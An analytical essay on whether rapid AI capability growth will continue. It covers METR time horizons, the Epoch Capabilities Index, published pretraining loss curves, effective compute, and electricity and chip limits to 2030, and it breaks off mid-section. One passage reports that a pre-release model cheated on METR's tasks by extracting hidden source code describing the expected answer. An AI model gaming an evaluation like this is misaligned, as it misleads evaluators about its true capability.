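# How long rapid growth in frontier AI capability can last, and when planning for catastrophic risk should become urgent

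## What it means for AI growth to continue

The strongest general-purpose AI models have improved at a fast and fairly regular pace since about 2019, and progress sped up in 2025 and 2026. Researchers who measure this progress usually describe it as exponential, meaning that some measure of ability doubles every so many months. Nothing physical can double forever, so the growth must eventually slow. When it slows, and how capable the models are by then, matters a great deal to anyone preparing for catastrophic risks from AI, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI systems.

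### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other developers build these models in two main stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make similar predictions slightly better. Repeating this over a very large body of text takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent because text that a model predicts well takes few bits to store. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better.

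After pretraining comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Pretraining loss doesn't measure these gains, so a developer could improve only the reinforcement learning and release a much more capable product with the same loss.

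### The inputs, and effective compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One multiplication of two decimal numbers, for instance, is one FLOP. A recent frontier run uses roughly 10^26 FLOP. A single chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need about 8,000 years to do that many, while 100,000 such chips would need about a month. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, reports on its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, running them for longer and buying better ones.

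Compute is useful only with data to train on and algorithms that use both well. Researchers develop the algorithms by testing ideas on experiment compute, which is separate from the compute used for the final training run. AI systems now do part of this work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes models as increasingly used to build their successors. All of this takes money, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year.

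Forecasters often treat compute as the most important input. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, supports this view by arguing that the most valuable algorithms have been those that let developers use more compute, and that reinforcement learning can turn compute into new training data. But it also calls the role of algorithms a key uncertainty, since capability could exceed its predictions if compute turns out not to be the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives some sign of this. It reports that capabilities recently improved over a year in which training compute hardly grew, and suggests that better data is the more likely explanation.

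Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach a given capability with less training compute. To put it on the same scale as hardware, researchers use effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from algorithmic progress

If a new method reaches last year's capability with a third of the compute, the efficiency gain is 3. A developer who also uses five times as much compute as last year has 15 times the effective compute, and can expect roughly the capability the old method would have reached with 15 times last year's compute. The idea goes back at least to Hernandez and Brown's 2020 work on computer vision, which *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits as a forerunner.

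The concept has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that a new method brings the same gain at every scale, and some do not. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Second, the name "algorithmic" is misleading, because much of the gain comes from cleaner and better-chosen training text. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) paired the public model recipes of 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, and attributed a 12-fold efficiency gain to the data and a 3.7-fold gain to the models. Its largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than the round figure above, so the split at the frontier could be quite different.

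The growth rate of effective compute is very uncertain. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, this implies that effective compute grows about 50-fold a year, with a range of 10-fold to 250-fold.

### Doubling times

A doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double at its current rate. If the doubling time is *d* months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. For a doubling time of 7 months, that factor is 2^(12/7), or about 3.3.

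| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 5.8 years |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times | 3.3 years |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times | 3.0 years |

The top and bottom rows match real estimates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's original study found that the time horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth, so this change raises growth from 3.3 times a year to roughly 10.

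Yearly growth can also be converted to a doubling time in months, using *d* = 12/log₂(yearly growth). Fivefold growth a year means a doubling every 5.2 months. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly. In Epoch AI's data it grows 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. Training compute can keep outgrowing chip supply only while each training run uses a small share of the world's chips.

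### Three shapes of growth

**Exponential growth** has a constant doubling time. It happens when a quantity *x* grows in proportion to its current size, so that growth per month equals *r* × *x* for some fixed rate *r*. AI development has a loop of roughly this kind, in which better models attract more money, which buys the chips for better models.

In **faster-than-exponential growth**, each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 8 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time (8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ...) never exceeds 16 months, however many doublings there are. Growth would stop following this pattern well before then. The usual reason to expect such growth, at least for a while, is that AI systems that speed up AI research would shorten the time needed to develop their successors.

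A one-time jump to a higher rate of progress can look much like continuing acceleration on a chart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale computed from many benchmarks, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports a sharper break at OpenAI, where the logarithm of perplexity, a form of pretraining loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A single break of this kind doesn't show that the rate will keep changing.

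**S-shaped growth** starts out exponential and levels off below a ceiling. In the simplest version, growth per month equals *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*/*K*), where *K* is the ceiling. While *x* is much smaller than *K*, the last factor is so close to 1 that the ceiling has almost no effect. The invented numbers below illustrate this with three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double every period.

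| Period | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 8,676 | 985 |

At period 6, after almost six doublings, the lowest curve is only 6% below the exponential. An analyst whose measurements were off by 10% could not tell which column the data came from. Real processes are even harder to predict because nobody knows the form of the braking term either. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* plots several curves that start with the same value and slope and differ only in how the braking sets in. Their turning points and maximums vary widely.

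This problem has already undermined one attempt to identify when AI growth began to slow. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025, and found that the inflection point, where growth stops steepening, had passed on 6 June 2025. The paper conceded that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. It also fitted raw time horizons rather than logarithms, which gives the few newest models most of the weight. The next model released landed above the paper's curve, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts, and the 3.6-month doubling time came later the same year.

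Ge and colleagues' explanation of the trend may hold up longer than the curve they fitted to it. They treat capability as a product of separate technologies, such as pretrained models and the reasoning that reinforcement learning later added, each with its own S-curve. When one levels off, another takes over, and the product can look exponential for as long as new technologies keep arriving. Airspeed records followed this pattern as jets replaced propellers and each generation improved until it reached its limits. The records stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

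The shape of the growth curve also depends on the measure. Time horizons have grown exponentially, while the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year since September 2024, even though both measures cover largely the same models. The linear rise in the index is therefore not evidence that progress has slowed.

### Three questions that people run together

"Will AI growth continue?" can mean at least three things: whether capability will keep rising at all, whether it will keep rising at the present rate, and whether it will reach a particular dangerous level. People often answer one of these questions and think they have answered another.

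Take a rule of thumb from the Astral Codex Ten essay. If you know nothing about what drives a trend, your middle guess should be that it lasts about as long again as it has lasted already. Dating the trend from 2019 gives another seven years, and under the usual version of the rule the chance of it ending within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. But 2019 is the starting date for growth as such. The current rate is much younger. Counted from the speed-up of April 2024, the same rule gives under three years, and counted from the break in OpenAI's pretraining loss it gives less than one. So it is quite consistent to be confident that models will keep improving and doubtful that they will keep improving this fast. (The rule is also only for people who know nothing, and a good deal is known about chips, electricity and money.)

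Whether growth reaches a dangerous level depends on where that level is. If danger begins at 500 in the table above, all three quantities reach it around period 9 or 10, with the S-curve with the low ceiling only one period behind the exponential. If danger begins at 5,000, the exponential crosses that level soon after period 12, the higher S-curve crosses it about one period later, and the lower one never does. Every exponential ends as an S-curve, but we can't tell whether growth will become dangerous without knowing how high the ceiling is relative to the danger level.

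Nobody can say with confidence what level of AI capability would be dangerous, either. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that extrapolation works only for tasks on which models already show progress. Its example of a task without progress was proving a substantive new theorem without help, but AI systems have since proved many.

Slower growth may only delay when AI reaches a given level of capability. A level 32 times today's is five doublings away. That takes 18 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months, 35 months if it takes 7, and nearly six years if it takes 14. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examine how forecasts of the time horizon would change if developers could not keep expanding compute at the current pace through 2030.

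For planning, how soon models reach a given level of capability can matter as much as the level itself, because preparation takes time. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to get working and is needed by the time models reach that 32-fold level. If the doubling time is 14 months, work on it could wait almost three years. At 7 months, it has to start about now, and at 3.6 months, it should have started a year and a half ago.

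## Measured growth in model capability

The seven-month and 3.6-month doubling times in that calculation both come from METR's time horizons, the best-known measure of AI progress and probably the easiest to misread.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task in a large collection takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Speeding up a trading program by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours.

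These times come from more than 800 timed attempts by experienced professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the length is four hours.

AI models then attempt the same tasks, typically six to eight times per task. Each model uses software that lets it run commands and read the results. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, regardless of how long the model took.

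Models pass short tasks more often than long ones, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to this decline for each model. If *t* is the length of a task and *p* the probability that the model passes it, the curve is

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*β*

METR chooses *h* and *β* to make the observed passes and failures as likely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are even, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with a one-hour horizon and a *β* of 1 has odds of 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a 15-minute task and 1 to 4 (20%) on a four-hour task. Real curves tend to be a bit flatter. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, compared with a quarter in this example.

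The last step is to plot the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fit a straight line to the logarithms. The slope gives the doubling time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, the horizon is 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. The method therefore doesn't force growth to be exponential.

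AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. The model's chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks near that length, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

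The human times are also based on how long a capable newcomer takes. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some tasks from METR's own codebase, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues measured how long a task, timed by how long it takes skilled humans, AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. They estimated that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and that it was around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

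In January 2026, METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks, repaired or removed flawed ones, and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The revised suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. METR considers the new suite an improvement, but the change of tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 by a fifth.

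By May 2026 models were becoming too capable for this suite too, and METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 3.6-month estimate from November comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks for the best public models.

| Published | Models covered | Task suite | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
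| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 7 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | Original | 165 days (5.4 months) |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | Original | 109 days (3.6 months) |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | Recent | New, harder tasks | 3.6 months |

METR's January data already implied a doubling time of 3.6 months or less for models since 2024, which is faster than the newest estimate. Most of the change from the seven-month trend had therefore happened before 2026.

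### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A time horizon depends on one collection of tasks, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. To join benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the expected score *s* of a model on a benchmark follows

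*s* / (1 − *s*) = e^(*a*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer estimates all these numbers together from a table of scores.

Many cells of the table can be empty, as the reference note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. The method can compare an old model with a new one that took none of the same benchmarks, if an intermediate model took both the old model's easy benchmark and the new model's hard one. The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is a less interpretable unit. An ECI point has no meaning by itself, unlike an hour of human work.

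The index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Models without this ability have gained six points a year, according to Epoch AI. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That gap is about four months of progress at the trend rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record later that month.

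ECI can grow linearly while METR's time horizon grows exponentially because the logarithm of the horizon plays the same role in METR's formula as *C* does in ECI's. When that logarithm rises steadily, the horizon doubles at regular intervals, so the two trends are the same kind of growth in different units. If both trends hold, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to roughly four ECI points.

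Neither unit truly measures how much better one model is than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody can show that a rise from 160 to 170 on the ECI is as large an improvement as one from 130 to 140. The objection applies to any claim that AI progress has sped up or slowed down by some factor. It is weaker when several measures built in different ways change pace at about the same time, as the ECI and the time horizon did in 2024.

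### The published loss curves

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems. It summarises broad ability in one number, saturates more slowly than a benchmark, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. For those reasons, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve on 22 November 2026, as part of a proposal for common limits on frontier development. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in response on 4 December.

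Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then started falling with GPT-5.3. An article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives losses of 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November.

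The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI had little held-out text to test on and may not have corrected for a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model processes. But the tokenizer changed with GPT-4o, well before the curve began to fall steeply, so it is unlikely to explain the bend.

Anthropic's curve is smoother. 机器之心 describes it as turning sharply downward in 2026, but the released models give only weak support for that:

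| Period | Models | Fall in loss | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025 | Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.018 |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
| April to November 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.250 to 0.237 | 0.022 |

Anthropic also has an unreleased November model with a loss of 0.225. Using it as the endpoint of the last period doubles the rate to 0.043 a year, but this exaggerates the speed, because it compares a model at its release with one that customers don't have yet. The two companies' loss values come from different text and tokenizers, so we can compare the shapes of their curves but not the values. Anthropic's curve shows no speed-up close to the sevenfold one in OpenAI's.

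Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and Kaplan's data show how much ability it can miss as a result. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, compared with 174 on the standard version. Anthropic has also scored OpenAI's models on its version.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
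| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with practically the same loss. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3, despite a clearly lower loss. Judged by loss alone, OpenAI would have appeared to make very little progress from 2023 to 2025. Anthropic's scores also rose without a change in loss: three successive Claude Sonnet models with a loss of 0.279 scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

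In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. According to 机器之心, METR estimated on 24 November that OpenAI's loss was falling 4 to 10 times faster than before, but found no matching speed-up in the ECI. Better pretraining may take time to show up in finished products, or the loss numbers may exaggerate the gain. Either way, loss falling seven times faster doesn't mean that models become more capable seven times faster.

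### How wrong the time horizons could be

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's long tasks at least some of the time, and estimates of their time horizons became very imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace.

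To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 failed few. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once.

The interval also affects how to interpret the 27-hour horizon in METR's November results. An increase from 12 hours in February to 27 is little more than one doubling in nine months, which would be a return to the old, slower trend. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours rather than 12, the increase is 2.3 doublings, or one every 3.8 months. The November tasks are also harder, so horizons from the two suites don't belong on the same trend line.

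The human times for long tasks are mostly guesses. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite. In Alexander Barry's technical note for METR (2026), about 80% of guessed times fall within a factor of four of the true length. Guesses for the longest tasks are also more likely to be too high, because some tasks rank among the longest only because their times were overestimated. Barry's rough correction lowers the best models' time horizons by about 30%, but he could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

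The fitted curve can give odd results near the edge of the suite. When Barry replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the scores had only improved. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the curve shallower. Without those failures, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public had an even larger effect, reducing the horizon to about seven hours.

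Cheating makes a model's time horizon even harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

All of this affects the horizons much more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis in late November and carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final estimates. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%.

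The doubling time depends only on the ratios between horizons, so scaling every human time by the same factor doesn't change it. If every time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles, and the line on the logarithmic plot moves up without getting steeper. Only an error that varies with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, and the public data can't rule this out. In that case, the long tasks are longer than METR thinks, and the horizon has grown faster than METR reports.

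A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by only a little over four months. For planning, it matters more whether that pace will last, because being wrong about that could shift the date by years.

### Tasks that a program can't grade

METR's time horizon tasks, like the tasks that reinforcement learning handles best, have results that a program can check right away. Developers can therefore train their models on much the same kind of work that METR tests, and progress on the tests may be faster than progress on other kinds of work.

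Some of the evidence for this comes from the paper that introduced the method, in which Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark.

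METR's November update added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR employees considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The wording of these results is the press's rather than METR's. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

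Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee.

How much this matters depends on whether models are merely behind on such work or also improving more slowly. If their horizon on judgment-heavy tasks is ten times shorter but doubles just as fast, they are 3.3 doublings behind, which is one year at the current pace. If it doubles more slowly, the gap keeps widening. Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on their messier and cleaner tasks, and METR later found exponential growth in several other domains, though the horizons differed in length. These results suggest that models are merely behind. But even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, and there is much less evidence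 for work like choosing a research direction, where it can take months to find out whether the choice was good.

### A lasting change of rate or a single jump?

The ECI has climbed in a straight line at its new, faster rate for more than two years, and time horizons have kept doubling in much less than seven months. If reasoning models had only given AI a one-time boost, capability would have jumped in 2024 and then gone back to growing at its old rate.

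Part of the growth in time horizons before 2025 was easier to achieve than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in how difficult they are for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of an hour. But horizons kept growing quickly beyond that range, so it can't fully explain the growth.

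There is much less evidence that growth is still accelerating. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which looks like steady acceleration. METR's later estimates don't continue that pattern. They were 89 days in January, for models since 2024, and about 110 days in November. The task suites and periods differ too much to say that growth slowed in 2026, but these numbers don't suggest that it sped up.

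Anthropic's version of the ECI shows a similar trend for released models. Claude's score rose 49 points between June 2024 and November 2026, or about 20 a year. It rose 9.5 points from Fable 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 in November, a rate of 23 a year, which is only slightly faster.

Anthropic's unreleased models rose from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November, a rate of 42 points a year. This could be the start of a second speed-up. It would fit with the faster fall in OpenAI's loss and with METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate (discussed in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). But the evidence is only three models from one company over three months. If the speed-up is real, it should show up in released models during 2027.

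*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four growth curves that fit METR's results equally well but give very different forecasts. Fitting more elaborate curves to the same data won't show which forecast is right. The safest reading of the public record is that growth became faster in 2024 and has continued at that rate.

### When a long task is really many short ones

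METR could keep adding longer tasks, but at some point the time horizon may stop being a meaningful measure. METR counts something as a single task only if it can't be trivially divided. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that most very long projects are more like the thousand maths problems than they seem. Several people can't usefully share the job of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has separate parts, but they affect one another so much that one person would probably finish it fastest. A month-long project divides fairly well. Work that would take one person years nearly always has to be divided, and Cotra suggests that many big software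 projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

If she is right, AI agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would manage the project and assign pieces of work, while others would do the work and keep records. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from an 80-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one, about a year of human work, should take almost 17 months, but with good enough division of labour it might take hardly any time. An 80-hour horizon is 1.6 doublings above 27 hours, or less than six months away at the current pace, although that is for a 50% success rate and consistent success would come later.

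Cotra thinks splitting projects up for agents probably won't work completely, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheaper and more patient than people and can do far more planning and documentation than a human team would tolerate, so it might work for a surprisingly large share of software projects. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large human team would need. A project that would take one person a year but a large team three weeks would then count as a three-week task.

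## Chips, electricity and the length of training runs

More chips, better chips and longer training runs can't keep adding compute at the same rate indefinitely. Most published estimates of these limits come from Epoch AI.

### Whether training compute can keep growing to 2030

When Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* in August 2024, training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run of 2030 would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Compute increased by about the same factor from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

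Epoch AI examined whether electricity, chips, training data or the delays when chips exchange results might limit the size of training runs. For electricity and chips, it used the plans of utilities and manufacturers to project supply in 2030, and assumed that one company could get 10% to 40% of it. It calculated the largest run the company could complete in two to nine months. The study did not consider whether anyone would pay for such a run.

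Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would provide the same computing power.

| Constraint | Projected supply for one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
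| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (units of text) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays between chips | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, and that electricity would run short first, followed by chips.

Epoch AI based its electricity estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Those chips, with cooling and other equipment, needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute but need only about 200 times as much power, because Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and the run to last three times as long. That comes to about 6 gigawatts, or about six times what an aluminum smelter draws.

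Epoch AI expected US data center capacity to grow from 40 gigawatts to 90 by 2030, with 60 of the 90 going to uses other than AI. If the largest AI company held a third of the remaining 30 and put 80% of its share into a single run, it would have 8 gigawatts, not much more than the 6 needed for a run of the target size. By the central estimate, there would be enough chips for a run more than four times that size, so electricity looked like the tighter limit.

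Communication delays matter much less. During training, chips process a batch of text and combine their results before starting the next batch. Epoch AI considered data centers across the US connected by an 11,000 km loop of optical fiber, where combining the results takes at least 0.11 seconds. A 300-day run has time for 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP, 300 times the target.

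Electricity is scarce mainly because new supply takes so long to connect. Epoch AI estimated that the power supply for a training run would cost only about 40% as much as the chips, even in 2030. But in 2024 a new US transmission line took about ten years, new power plants waited five years on average for a grid connection, and a transformer could take two years to arrive. Gas and solar plants took less than two years to build, so generating power next to the data center is attractive, though a gas plant goes up that fast only if the builder can get turbines and a pipeline. Epoch AI thought a large expansion would take three to five years from the decision to start, so developers who want the power in 2030 have to commit by 2027.

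A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found no single obstacle that would clearly stop the trend before 2030. It projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run, which would put the largest 2030 run at about 5 × 10^29 FLOP.

Also in 2025, Epoch AI and the power research institute EPRI estimated that the largest runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The largest runs at the time drew just over 0.1. The estimate rests on a simple relation:

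growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in chip efficiency × growth in run length)

If training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, energy efficiency by 1.4 and run length by 1.15, the power needed for a training run grows by a factor of 2.8 a year. This is within the forecast range of 2.2 to 2.9.

Epoch AI and EPRI didn't model in detail whether anyone could supply this much power, and they were least sure about the top of the range. But they thought the US could have more than 50 gigawatts of AI data centers by 2030, rather than the 30 in the 2024 study. With the same assumptions about one company's share, a single run could then get 13 gigawatts. That power wouldn't all have to be in one place, since Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses.

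### Why runs can't keep getting longer

A longer run gets more compute out of the same chips. Epoch AI found that frontier runs have lengthened about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Many runs now last more than 100 days. At that rate, run length would grow from 100 days to a year in less than four years.

Developers have good reason to stop before that. Chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way, so a rival who starts later and finishes on the same day can end up with the better model. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of *G* a year. A run of *L* years that must end on a given date uses the chips and algorithms available *L* years earlier, so its effective compute is proportional to

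*L* × *G*^(−*L*)

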